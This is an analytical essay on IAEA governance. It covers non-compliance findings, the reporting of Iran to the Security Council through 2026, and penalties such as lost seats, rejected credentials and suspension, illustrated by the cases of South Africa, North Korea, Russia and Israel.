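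Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design on the black market, but in December 2003 it gave up its weapons programme and let inspectors in. In March 2004 the Board found that Libya had been in non-compliance, praised it for cooperating, and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Romanian and Libyan cases established that a finding of non-compliance didn't have to be a step towards sanctions.

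### South Korea, Egypt and an uneven standard

Later in 2004 the Board had a chance to use the Libyan formula again. In August South Korea told the agency about several undeclared experiments. Its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers in 2000 to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, not far below weapons grade. Mohamed ElBaradei called the failure to report this a serious concern. In summing up the Board's discussion in November, the chair repeated the concern and welcomed South Korea's cooperation, but the Board made no finding of non-compliance.

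Egypt's case came up early in 2005. Egypt had not declared some of its uranium, or experiments that irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium. ElBaradei reported this as a matter of concern, and again the Board made no finding.

In both cases the quantities were small and the government helped the inspectors, which is the obvious defence of the Board's decisions. South Korea had also disclosed its experiments itself, after accepting an Additional Protocol. But Article XII.C makes no exception for small breaches or for states that cooperate. The Board had reported Romania, which volunteered its secret and had separated less plutonium than South Korea, and Libya, which was cooperating fully by then.

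Alliances might explain the difference, since South Korea is an American ally and Egypt a close partner. Rotte, Alberty and colleagues, who studied both cases, blame alliance politics. But alliances don't explain every case. The Board reported Romania in 1992, when its new government was courting the West, and Libya in 2004, when it was repairing its relations with Washington. Both were willing to be reported, whereas South Korea lobbied hard against it. So the Board has reported states that accepted it and states that defied the inspectors, but it did not report South Korea, a friendly state that objected.

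This evidence suggests the Board doesn't apply the standard evenly. Iran had concealed far more than South Korea or Egypt, so a consistent Board would still have found Iran in breach. But a finding against South Korea "for information" would have done little harm and would have weakened Iran's complaint of double standards.

### Fourteen votes on Iran

In September 2005 the Board found that Iran's years of concealment amounted to non-compliance. The United States wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council immediately. Its ambassador, Gregory Schulte, told the Board that "our statute requires us to make this report", according to Scoop's *U.S. Believes It Is Time To Report Iran to Security Council*. The resolution's European sponsors preferred to hold the report back as a threat. The Board sent it in February 2006, a little over four months after the finding.

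| Vote | Main purpose | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Find Iran in breach | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained | Yes |
| February 2006 | Report it to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| November 2009 | Censure a secret enrichment plant | 25 | 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| November 2011 | Express concern about weapons work | 32 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
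| September 2012 | Press for answers about that work | 31 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| June 2020 | Demand access to two sites | 25 | 2 | 7 | No | Abstained |
| June 2022 | Demand answers on uranium traces | 30 | 2 | 3 | No | Abstained |
| November 2022 | Call those answers urgent | 26 | 2 | 5 | No | – |
| June 2024 | Repeat the demand | 20 | 2 | 12 | No | – |
| November 2024 | Ask for a comprehensive report | 19 | 3 | 12 | No | – |
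| June 2025 | Find Iran in breach again | 19 | 3 | 11 | No | – |
| November 2025 | Demand data on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | No | – |
| June 2026 | Demand data and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | No, very likely | – |
| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | No | – |

Where India's column has a dash, press reports usually named only the states that voted no, and India wasn't one of them. The IAEA's text gives the vote count for June 2026 but doesn't name the three opponents. Two of them were almost certainly Russia and China, which had condemned the draft in a joint statement with Iran, according to Iran Daily.

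India cast its early votes against Iran just after agreeing with the United States to open up civilian nuclear trade. Congress still had to approve that agreement, so India had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

### Why Russia and China changed sides

Russia and China abstained in 2005, when the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. They voted for the report in February 2006, after Iran had restarted its enrichment research and the Council's five permanent members and Germany had agreed that the Council would wait until March before acting.

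For the next few years these six governments negotiated with Iran as a group, and they worked out the resolutions of 2009, 2011 and 2012 among themselves before bringing them to the Board. Russia and China also voted for UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. They often weakened the texts first, but they had little reason to oppose a resolution they had helped to write.

The Board didn't vote on Iran again until June 2020. In the meantime, the six reached a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and the United States abandoned it in 2018. When the E3 brought the 2020 resolution to the Board, Russia and China blamed Washington for the crisis and voted no.

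The loss of a shared policy after 2018 explains the timing of the break better than the war in Ukraine does, because the first no votes came twenty months before Russia's full-scale invasion. The war, for which Iran has supplied Russia with drones, probably hardened Russia's position. China has its own tie to Iran, since it buys most of Iran's exported oil.

Support fell among other governments too. Yes votes dropped from 32 in 2011 to 19 in November 2024, when only three members voted no. Most of the lost yes votes became abstentions.

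Support for the sponsors' resolutions has since partly recovered. The Board had the same 35 members in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, and each time 34 of them voted or abstained. The yes votes rose from 19 to 21 to 23, while abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8. This is surprising, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, which might have won Iran some sympathy. Iran's refusal to account for its enriched uranium seems to have mattered more than the war to the governments that switched.

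### From the finding to the report, 2025–26

The Board based its second finding on Rafael Grossi's report of May 2025, in which he concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The three places had been part of a structured programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran then kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when it removed them. Inspectors don't know where these items went, or whether Iran has used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared material, or still has it outside inspection.

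The United States and the E3 drafted a resolution, which the Board adopted on 12 June 2025. In IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board used all three of its legal grounds:

- Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities were non-compliance under Article XII.C.
- The agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, which is the test in Article 19.
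- Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4.

The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It put off deciding the "timing and content" of the report to the Security Council, and endorsed the talks then under way between the United States and Iran.

Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted no, and two members did not vote, according to DW. Iran announced the same day that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at Fordow. Israel attacked the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. UN Geneva's account of the vote (2025) had already mentioned an impending Israeli attack. The finding probably didn't cause the attack, since Israel could hardly have planned it overnight, but the finding did make it easier to justify.

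On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president approved the decision a week later (UN News, 2025). The September agreement in Cairo was meant to bring inspectors back. But that month the E3 completed a separate process in New York that restored the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal. The sanctions took effect again on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

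In November 2025 the Board demanded precise information on Iran's enriched uranium and nuclear sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Niger voted no with Russia and China, and that Iran then formally ended the Cairo agreement. The resolution also restored Grossi's duty to report on Iran under the revived UN resolutions, so the Security Council was receiving his reports well before the Board formally reported its finding.

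Nearly a year after the finding, the Board had still not sent its own report. On 10 June 2026 it told Iran to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it "without delay". Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) noted that this could complicate American talks with Iran. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the non-compliance finding to this meeting, but in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) the Board only recalls the finding it made a year earlier.

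Governments had delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council to allow a final push for diplomacy, a senior Western diplomat said, according to Liechtenstein's *UN nuclear agency members draft resolution reporting Iran* (2026). The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding it in breach. Thirteen other countries, including Argentina, Chile, Japan and Peru, had joined the four sponsors of the resolution. The Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution, the two earlier ones that contained the findings, and his latest report to the UN in New York, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

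On the same day, the Board ended its finding of non-compliance against Syria, fifteen years after reporting the breach. Syria's new government had helped inspectors resolve all their questions, and the Board commended it (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Board can therefore reverse a finding with another resolution, but in Syria's case it did so only after the fall of the government that had hidden the reactor.

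Iran's latest referral to the Security Council had less effect than its 2006 referral, because Russia and China now oppose new measures and can veto them. Grossi went to New York in October to ask Iran to grant immediate access, which he called its "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

The next Board meeting, in November 2026, seems to have been quieter. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported on 19 November that the four Western governments had accused Iran of "stonewalling", but it mentioned no new draft resolution. The Board had already reported Iran, so it had little left to threaten except penalties that would hardly affect the country.

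### Was the Board right to report Iran?

In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors argued mainly that the Statute required the Board to make the report. They said that the Board had postponed it at successive meetings to give Iran time, and that Iran had responded by allowing no inspections between the June and September meetings. The resolution therefore had "one narrow purpose", to complete a step the Board was already required to take, and did not rule out a diplomatic settlement.

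The Statute supports the governments that say the Board had a duty to report Iran, but their delay weakens the argument. If the report was mandatory, the Board should have sent it within weeks, as it did with North Korea. Instead, these governments used it as leverage for more than a year and then presented it as a legal formality. Waiting was reasonable while the United States and Iran were talking, but it makes the choice of September 2026 look as political as Iran says it was.

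Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said there was no basis for a referral because Iran had not been in non-compliance. He blamed the alleged violations on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which the Board made the day before the first attack and which covered failures going back to 2019. They are a better explanation for the complaints of 2026, which are mostly about material that inspectors can no longer see because of the war.

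*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025) gives a fuller version of Iran's case. Najafi, Iran's ambassador, argued that the bombing had made inspections at damaged sites "legally impossible and materially impracticable", since the sites were probably contaminated and Iran couldn't safely send even its own technicians there. He also complained that the sponsors never mentioned the attacks, one of which the United States had carried out itself. He was right about the omission, and the Board repeated it in June 2026, when it deplored a year without access but did not say why the inspectors had left.

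The sponsors answered in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency saw no technical or safety reason for inspectors to stay away. Their stronger point was the underground plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the 2025 war. Inspectors have never seen it, and radiation can't explain why Iran won't even tell them exactly where it is.

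Fear of another attack might be a good reason for Iran to suspend inspections. Iran told member states in November 2026 that whatever inspectors learned would reach the United States, a Board member at war with Iran, and that nobody could guarantee it would not be used for targeting. Washington was also offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The agency keeps inspection details confidential, but the Director General's reports to the Board have to describe what a state has and roughly where. The safeguards agreement does not let a state suspend inspections for this reason. But the founders did not plan for a Board member bombing the sites that the agency inspects, and the sponsors have not offered Iran a practical answer.

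Najafi's other legal argument was that the Board had already closed all the old questions in December 2015. The Board did close its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work then, as part of the nuclear deal. But most of the 2025 finding concerns uranium traces that inspectors detected later, so the Board couldn't have settled those questions in 2015.

A 2012 NewsClick article made a more general objection, arguing that the agency may lawfully check only whether a state has diverted the material it declared. On this view Iran was in full compliance. But Iraq would have passed the same test in 1990, and the Board rejected this reading in 1995, when it endorsed checks that states' declarations are complete.

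Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the referral lacked a legal basis and politicised a technical matter. The Russian ambassador called it "disgraceful", according to Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board’s ‘disgraceful’ resolution against Iran* (2026). They also maintain that the UN resolutions on Iran expired in October 2025 and that the E3 never validly restored them. Even if they are right, the Board can still report a breach, because that power comes from the Statute. The accusation of politics is partly fair, but it applies to both sides, since Russia and China supported the same procedure against Iran in 2006.

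### What Iran did after each resolution

Governments usually justify a resolution by saying it will persuade Iran to cooperate. Iran's next moves give them little support.

| Resolution | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | Restarted enrichment research in January 2006 |
| February 2006 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| November 2009 | Announced plans for ten more enrichment plants |
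| June 2020 | Let inspectors into both disputed sites by the end of September |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 monitoring cameras |
| November 2022 | Began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow |
| November 2024 | Sharply increased its output of 60 per cent uranium |
| June 2025 | Announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges |
| November 2025 | Formally ended the Cairo agreement |
| June 2026 | Allowed no inspections for the next three months |
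| September 2026 | Allowed inspectors into Bushehr only |

IAEA (2025) confirms the timing of the 2006 decision, recording that Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006. Iran often said openly that it was retaliating. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* also describes Iran's habit of expanding nuclear work or restricting inspectors after a rebuke.

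The table contains only one clear example of a resolution producing cooperation, which suggests that resolutions don't regularly do so. It doesn't prove that they made Iran behave worse. The Board tends to act when relations are already deteriorating, and Iran may have planned some of the steps that followed anyway and used a resolution as the excuse. In 2025 the bombing did far more to end inspections than any vote.

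The 2020 example differed from the others because the Board asked for access to two named places, which Iran could grant without giving up enrichment or admitting to a weapons programme. Iran was also trying to preserve what remained of the nuclear deal. The demands of 2025 and 2026 required Iran to explain decades of concealment and tell people it regarded as enemies where its most valuable material was.

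Iran has made more concessions before votes than after them, such as its offers on monitoring in 2021 and on its uranium stock in November 2024. These concessions were small and reversible, but they suggest that threatening to act gave the Board more influence than acting did. But a threat stops working if the Board never acts on it, and by September 2026 the report had been postponed for more than a year.

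Resolutions can also work by helping governments put pressure on a state together. The 2006 report led to several rounds of UN sanctions, which helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 deal, although American and European sanctions on oil and banking probably hurt Iran more. The process took nine years and required the cooperation of Russia and China.

Iran has conceded very little since the September 2026 report. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant on 12–15 September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but Iran then told the agency that it would not discuss wider monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack. It promised to resume its safeguards obligations in full once conditions allowed. Grossi's staff suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back. Inspectors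 had last verified Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the June 2025 war, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks.

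## How a member is penalised or excluded

A state that the Board reports to the Security Council remains a full member of the IAEA. It can still speak, vote and stand for office unless governments also impose a separate penalty. There are six such penalties, listed here from mildest to harshest.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Majority needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a state out of an elected seat | Its area group, or the Conference | Simple, in the Conference | Article VI |
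| Dropping a state from a designated seat | Outgoing Board | Simple | Article VI |
| Cutting technical assistance | Board, if the state has not corrected a breach | Simple | Article XII.C |
| Taking away its vote | Automatic at two years' arrears | None, though the Conference can make an exception | Article XIX.A |
| Rejecting its delegates' credentials | Conference | Simple | The Conference's own rules |
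| Suspending its rights of membership | Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Two-thirds, in the Conference | Article XIX.B |

Technical assistance is the only one of these that Article XII.C lets the Board cut by itself. The Board can also ask for equipment back and tell other members to stop their own assistance. In March 2007 it froze or restricted 22 of Iran's 55 technical projects, although it did so to comply with new UN sanctions.

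Credentials are the papers in which a government names its delegates. They are supposed to show only that the right authority signed them, so rejecting them over a government's policies goes beyond their purpose. But rejecting credentials keeps a delegation out of that session of the Conference as effectively as suspension would, and it takes a simple majority of the votes cast rather than two-thirds.

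### What suspension would take away

Under Article XIX.B, the IAEA can suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it, so one breach is not enough. It has never suspended a member.

The Statute provides no way to expel a member. IAEA's *Legal Opinion on the Suspension of a Member State* (1988), which Mexico requested for the Group of 77, confirms this and contrasts the Statute with the UN Charter, which allows expulsion. According to the opinion, a suspended state would lose its place and vote in the Conference, its eligibility for election to the Board, its technical assistance, and the documents members routinely receive. It might also lose research contracts, sales to the agency and the chance to host meetings.

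A suspended state would still owe its dues. Its safeguards agreements would also remain in force, because they have never depended on membership, so the IAEA would keep its legal right to inspect.

The Statute doesn't explain how a suspended state gets its rights back. The lawyers assumed that the Board and the Conference would both have to act, and they found no rule requiring a two-thirds majority. It could therefore be easier to restore a state's rights than to suspend them. The lawyers mentioned only election to the Board, so it is unclear whether a suspended state could keep a designated seat.

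### South Africa

The 1988 opinion names no country, but the Group of 77 was almost certainly thinking of South Africa. South Africa had held Africa's designated seat for twenty years. In 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review this, and in June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead.

The decision was hard to defend under the Statute's test of technical advancement. South Africa was a major uranium producer, had a larger research reactor than Egypt's and was building an enrichment plant. Governments objected to apartheid, which Article VI doesn't mention, and used the vague phrase "most advanced" to act on that objection.

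The Conference went further in December 1979, when it met in New Delhi and rejected the South African delegation's credentials. The UN General Assembly had done the same in 1974. South Africa stayed away from the Conference for the next fourteen years but remained a member.

In June 1987 the Board recommended suspending South Africa, and the Conference was due to decide in September. Just as the Conference opened, President P. W. Botha announced that South Africa was willing to discuss joining the NPT. The Conference postponed the decision, and did so again in 1988.

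South Africa had no finished nuclear bomb when it lost its Board seat in 1977. It had six by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. It joined the NPT in 1991, and in March 1993 de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built the bombs and dismantled them. Inspectors checked its account against its records and its remaining uranium. The Conference accepted a South African delegation again in 1994, after the country's first election open to all races, and the Board soon gave back its designated seat.

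### How Taiwan and North Korea left

The Republic of China, the government on Taiwan, lost its place without the use of Article XIX. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China, and the Board did the same that December. Legally this expelled nobody, because China was still the member and only its representative had changed. But the government on Taiwan had no vote or appeal afterwards, and the People's Republic didn't take up membership until 1984, so no government represented China for twelve years.

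Inspections in Taiwan continued after it lost its seat, under agreements that included the United States, and they continue today. They mattered because Taiwan was doing research that could have led to a bomb. The United States made it stop some of this work in the 1970s and close its largest research reactor in 1988. Taiwan could hardly throw the inspectors out in response to losing its seat, because it relied on the United States for nuclear fuel and for its defence.

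In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past plutonium production. On 10 June the Board cut off all technical assistance to the country except medical projects. Three days later North Korea left the agency.

The IAEA Statute lets any member leave by giving written notice to the United States, which keeps the treaty's official papers. North Korea therefore had to send its notice to its main adversary. A departing member has only to pay its dues for that year and meet its obligations under agency projects.

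The assistance had been worth little, and the United States was seeking UN sanctions at the same time, so the Board's decision probably prompted North Korea's withdrawal but was not the main reason for it. The withdrawal did not end inspections immediately. The agency held that the safeguards agreement remained binding because the NPT required it. Under a deal North Korea made with the United States that October, inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor a freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. North Korea has never rejoined the agency.

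### Venezuela's missing vote

The penalty for unpaid dues is the only one in recent years to have stopped a sitting Board member from voting. Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) reports that Venezuela was "not allowed to take part" when the Board voted on Iran on 10 June 2026. According to Newsday, the one member that didn't vote was in arrears, so that member must have been Venezuela.

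A member in arrears also missed the September vote to report Iran to the Security Council. The diplomats quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* didn't name the member, but it was very probably Venezuela, which still had its seat. Otherwise, Venezuela must have paid up and another member must have fallen two years behind.

Venezuela may have had no vote for its entire two-year term, which ended in September 2026. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) lists Venezuela as reportedly not voting in November 2024, but gives no reason. In each of the four later votes on Iran during that term, at least one member did not vote.

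Its vote would not have changed any of those results. If it had voted with Russia and China in June 2026, the resolution would still have passed by 21 to 4. But a missing vote can decide an election for Director General, because it works like an abstention. If one of twelve opponents is in arrears, the other eleven are too few to block the candidate.

The rule is attractive because it applies automatically, so nobody has to accuse a government or find a majority against it. But it can work against states under financial sanctions, which may have the money and be unable to send it. This happened to Iran at the United Nations, where it recovered its vote in 2022 only after South Korea paid its dues from frozen Iranian funds. In such cases, Article XIX.A lets the Conference restore the vote of a member that cannot pay for reasons "beyond the control of the member". The government has to ask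 the other members for this exception, and some of them may be imposing the sanctions.

### Keeping Iran and Syria out of office

Governments find it easier to stop a state from getting a Board seat than to take one away. In 2008 Iran and Syria both wanted the seat open to the Middle East and South Asia group. Iran stood aside for Syria. The United States and its allies lobbied against Syria, which inspectors were then investigating over the building Israel had bombed. Syria withdrew at the Conference, and Afghanistan took the seat.

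The opponents never had to prove a breach or win a vote. They only had to make an uncontested election impossible, since a group that can't agree on its candidate has to face a ballot of the whole Conference. (The twelve arealess states can't even get this far.)

The same approach has failed against Iran in the Conference. In September 2025 Iran became a vice-president of the Conference after its area group nominated it, despite American objections. According to Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that everyone should respect the groups' choices and that "one country cannot prevent it".

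A year later Iran won a seat on the General Committee, the Conference's steering committee, less than a week after the Board had reported Iran to the Security Council. Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026) attributes the news to Iran's mission, and Sputnik's *Iran Wins IAEA Committee Seat Despite US Effort to Block It* (2026) relays it. Sputnik's Chinese edition reports that an Iranian spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said the question went to a vote and the United States lost heavily. Press TV is Iranian state media and Sputnik is Russian state media, and the margin is hard to check without a published count.

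Iran's seat on the committee carries little power. According to the IAEA, the committee has fourteen members: the President, the eight vice-presidents and five others. But the committee examines delegates' credentials, so Iran now has a say in the first stage of the procedure that excluded South Africa in 1979 and Israel in 1982.

If Iran's account is roughly right, the vote also suggests that Iran can't be suspended for now. The Board could recommend suspension by a simple majority, and two findings of non-compliance might well count as persistent violation. But the United States would then need two-thirds of the votes cast in the Conference, where it apparently couldn't get half to oppose Iran's committee seat. Some governments may have been defending their area groups' right to choose rather than Iran, so they might vote differently on suspension, but the gap to two-thirds is large.

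The country that hosts the Conference can also exclude people. Austria revoked the visa of Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, before the 2026 Conference, and Press TV's *Iranian nuclear chief barred from IAEA conference* (2026) attributes this to American pressure. There may also have been a legal reason, since the UN sanctioned Eslami in 2008 and the measures it restored in 2025 include travel bans. Iran could still send other delegates. But the Statute promises delegates the privileges they need to do their work, and a host that chooses which delegates to admit would weaken that promise without any vote at the IAEA.

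In September 2026 Iran's mission in turn formally protested against American membership of the Board, calling it a deep conflict of interest, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. Iran has a point, since the United States votes on inspections of sites it has bombed. But Article VI has no rule on conflicts of interest, and the Board had already designated the United States for another year.

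### Why Russia still has its seat

Russia's position has been just as secure. Since Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine has called for limits on Russia's rights in the agency, and the European Union has objected to Russia's designation to the Board. No proposal to drop or suspend Russia appears to have reached a vote.

Russia failed to win re-election to the council of the UN's civil aviation agency in 2022 and to the OPCW's executive council in 2023. Each body's full membership votes on these seats, and a government can vote for another country without giving a reason. Russia never faces such a vote at the IAEA, because the outgoing Board designates it for a seat.

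The wording of Article VI would also make it hard for the Board to keep Russia out. Russia builds more reactors abroad than any other country and leads the world in uranium enrichment. If the Board left it out of the ten world leaders and chose South Korea, for example, none of the ten would be from Eastern Europe, and the Board would have to add that area's most advanced member, which is plainly Russia. To avoid this, governments would have to declare that Ukraine or another neighbour was more advanced, and the Board would grow to 36 members.

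The Board successfully used a similar fiction about Egypt in 1977, so the wording isn't an absolute barrier. The politics are harder than they were with South Africa, which had few defenders and little that the agency needed. Russia pays its share of the budget, supplies reactors and fuel to many members, and controls the Ukrainian nuclear plant where agency staff are stationed. The United States, which recently voted with Russia over attacks on Ukraine's power grid, is unlikely to lead a campaign against Russia.

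Suspending Russia would be harder still. Governments would have to show that it had persistently violated the Statute or an agreement under it, and invading Ukraine is more obviously a breach of the UN Charter. Russia's seizure of a nuclear plant covered by Ukraine's safeguards agreement gives them an argument, but they would also need two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference, where many developing countries prefer to abstain on the war.

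### Does exclusion work?

Supporters of exclusion argue that rules lose their authority if the states that break them help to judge everybody else. A designated seat is a privilege, and it seems reasonable to expect its holder to respect other members' nuclear plants. Opponents worry that an excluded state will retaliate against inspectors and that other governments will use the same penalty for worse reasons.

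The agency's penalties did not stop South Africa's weapons programme and were at most a small part of the reason it ended, though South Africa is the best example for supporters of penalties because it gave up its bombs and resumed its place in the agency. It finished every one of those bombs after losing its Board seat. De Klerk did say that the weapons had become an obstacle to the country's foreign relations, but he gave more weight to the end of the Cold War and the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. His government was also preparing to give up white rule, and it faced trade sanctions and an arms embargo that hurt far more than the loss of the seat.

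They may have prompted Botha's 1987 offer, which came when suspension was imminent. This looks much like Iran's habit of making concessions before a vote. Botha gave up little by making the offer, and South Africa took nearly four more years to join the NPT.

These cases only partly support the fear of losing access. Inspections continued in South Africa and Taiwan after their exclusion, and for eight years in North Korea after it walked out. But South Africa had kept its enrichment plant outside inspection from the start, so inspectors had little important access to lose. The danger is greater with a state like Iran, which still admits inspectors to some sites and has repeatedly cut their access after criticism alone. Suspending Iran would deprive it of some documents and technical projects, but would also give it a new excuse to keep inspectors away from its enriched uranium.

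The worry about precedent is better founded. The Conference rejected South Africa's credentials in 1979 and Israel's only three years later, and the United States then walked out. Governments that want to remove Russia for attacking another member would have to explain why the same rule shouldn't apply to the United States for bombing Iran. Some of them might accept that it should, but the United States, which pays a quarter of the budget, would not.

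## How the organs treat Israel and attacks on nuclear sites

The Conference rejected Israel's credentials in 1982 because Israel had bombed a nuclear site in Iraq the year before. This is the only time the agency's governing bodies have penalised a member for attacking another member's nuclear site.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on the reactor. Israel said that Iraq was about to produce nuclear bombs and would have used them mainly against Israel.

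On 12 June the Board condemned the attack and recommended that the Conference consider suspending Israel. Sigvard Eklund, then Director General, said that the raid was also an attack on the agency's safeguards. A week later the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for Resolution 487, which condemned the raid and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards.

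In September the Conference declared the raid an attack on the agency, cut off technical assistance to Israel, and agreed that in 1982 it would consider suspending Israel if Israel had not complied with Resolution 487. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982), the vote was 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions. The United States, Israel and six Latin American governments voted no. Iraq had wanted Israel suspended immediately. According to an American intelligence note, the National Security Archive's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), weeks of Western lobbying prevented this.

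Most of the abstainers also condemned the raid. European Community members had proposed their own text, which would have halted new assistance to Israel and threatened "most serious consequences" if it attacked again. They objected to tying suspension to safeguards because the Statute doesn't require a member to open all its facilities to inspectors, so refusing to do so could not be a persistent violation. Israel made the same argument and claimed an "immaculate record".

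India answered that Israel deserved suspension for attacking another member, whether or not it accepted safeguards. In 1982 Iraq told the UN General Assembly that the raid and Israel's refusal to comply with Resolution 487 had violated the Statute, citing Article IV.B. That article requires governments to consider whether a state will act in accordance with the UN Charter only when they admit it as a member, so Iraq was reading it too broadly. Peru objected on practical grounds that suspension would put Israel entirely beyond the agency's influence.

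### The forty-first vote

By the last afternoon of the 1982 Conference, delegates had already rejected a draft resolution to suspend Israel. Iraq then proposed accepting every delegation's credentials except Israel's, which needed only a simple majority. IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) gives the sequence:

1. The vote was 40 to 40, with 6 abstentions. The President, Domingo Siazon of the Philippines, announced that Iraq's amendment had failed.
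2. Madagascar's delegate said that he had been present during the vote and wanted to vote yes.
3. The agency's legal director advised Siazon to count the vote. On the Board the year before, he had accepted the vote of a governor who came back into the room late.
4. The United States appealed against Siazon's ruling and lost by 37 to 40, with 9 abstentions.
5. The amendment therefore passed by 41 to 40. The Conference then adopted the whole resolution, as amended, by 41 to 39, with 5 abstentions.

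Britain correctly objected that the Board case was different. The governor in that case had returned before the ballot ended, but Madagascar voted after the President had announced a tie, which one more vote would break. France said that counting a vote at that stage had no precedent.

The final vote also depended on Mexico, which had opposed the amendment but voted for the amended resolution, perhaps because the resolution approved everyone else's credentials. If Mexico had voted no again, there would have been another tie and the resolution would have failed.

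The one-sentence decision accepted the credentials report "with the exception of the credentials of the delegation from Israel" (IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1982)). The American, British and Italian delegations walked out. Canada stayed, but complained of "devious means" to get a result that governments couldn't achieve directly. The decision applied only to that session, which ended the same day, so Israel missed a few hours of the meeting.

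### How the United States came back

The American delegate had warned before the vote that his government would reconsider its participation. After the vote, the United States reduced its presence at the agency and suspended its payments, as the Director General told the UN General Assembly later that year. Congress then made further payments conditional on an assurance that Israel could take part fully as a member. The agency gave that assurance in 1983, and the United States returned.

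The agency conceded almost nothing, since Israel had never stopped being a member. But governments had learned that the United States was willing to withhold money over Israel. When Iran proposed rejecting Israel's credentials again in 1983, the Conference heard that the American delegation would withdraw if they were rejected, according to IAEA records, and Israel kept its place.

### Votes on Israel's nuclear capabilities

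Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but most governments assume it does. Arab states have repeatedly asked the Conference to adopt non-binding resolutions that express concern about "Israeli nuclear capabilities" and call on Israel to join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its facilities.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Yes votes as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
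| 1987 | 48 | 29 | 12 | 62% |
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | 16 | 52% |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | 23 | 47% |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | 32 | 46% |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | 44% |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | 33 | 41% |

The Conference adopted a resolution on Israel's nuclear capability in 1987, which Jewish Virtual Library reprints in *IAEA General Conference Resolution on Israel's Nuclear Capability*. Davenport's *Resolution on Israel Fails at IAEA* nevertheless describes the 2009 vote on a similar text as the first success after years of defeats.

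The sponsors' support fell only slightly, from 49 votes in 2009 to 43 in 2015. The number of states taking part rose from 110 to 137, and the increase was entirely in noes and abstentions. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the 2015 result a "great victory", according to Fox News' *UN nuclear conference votes down anti-Israel resolution, Netanyahu hails great victory*.

Lobbying probably decided the 2010 vote, which would have gone the other way if three countries had switched from no to yes. NDTV reported that the resolution failed only after intensive efforts by Western countries. Earlier that year, the parties to the NPT had agreed to an Egyptian plan for a 2012 conference on making the Middle East a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States argued that Israel would be less likely to attend if the IAEA singled it out.

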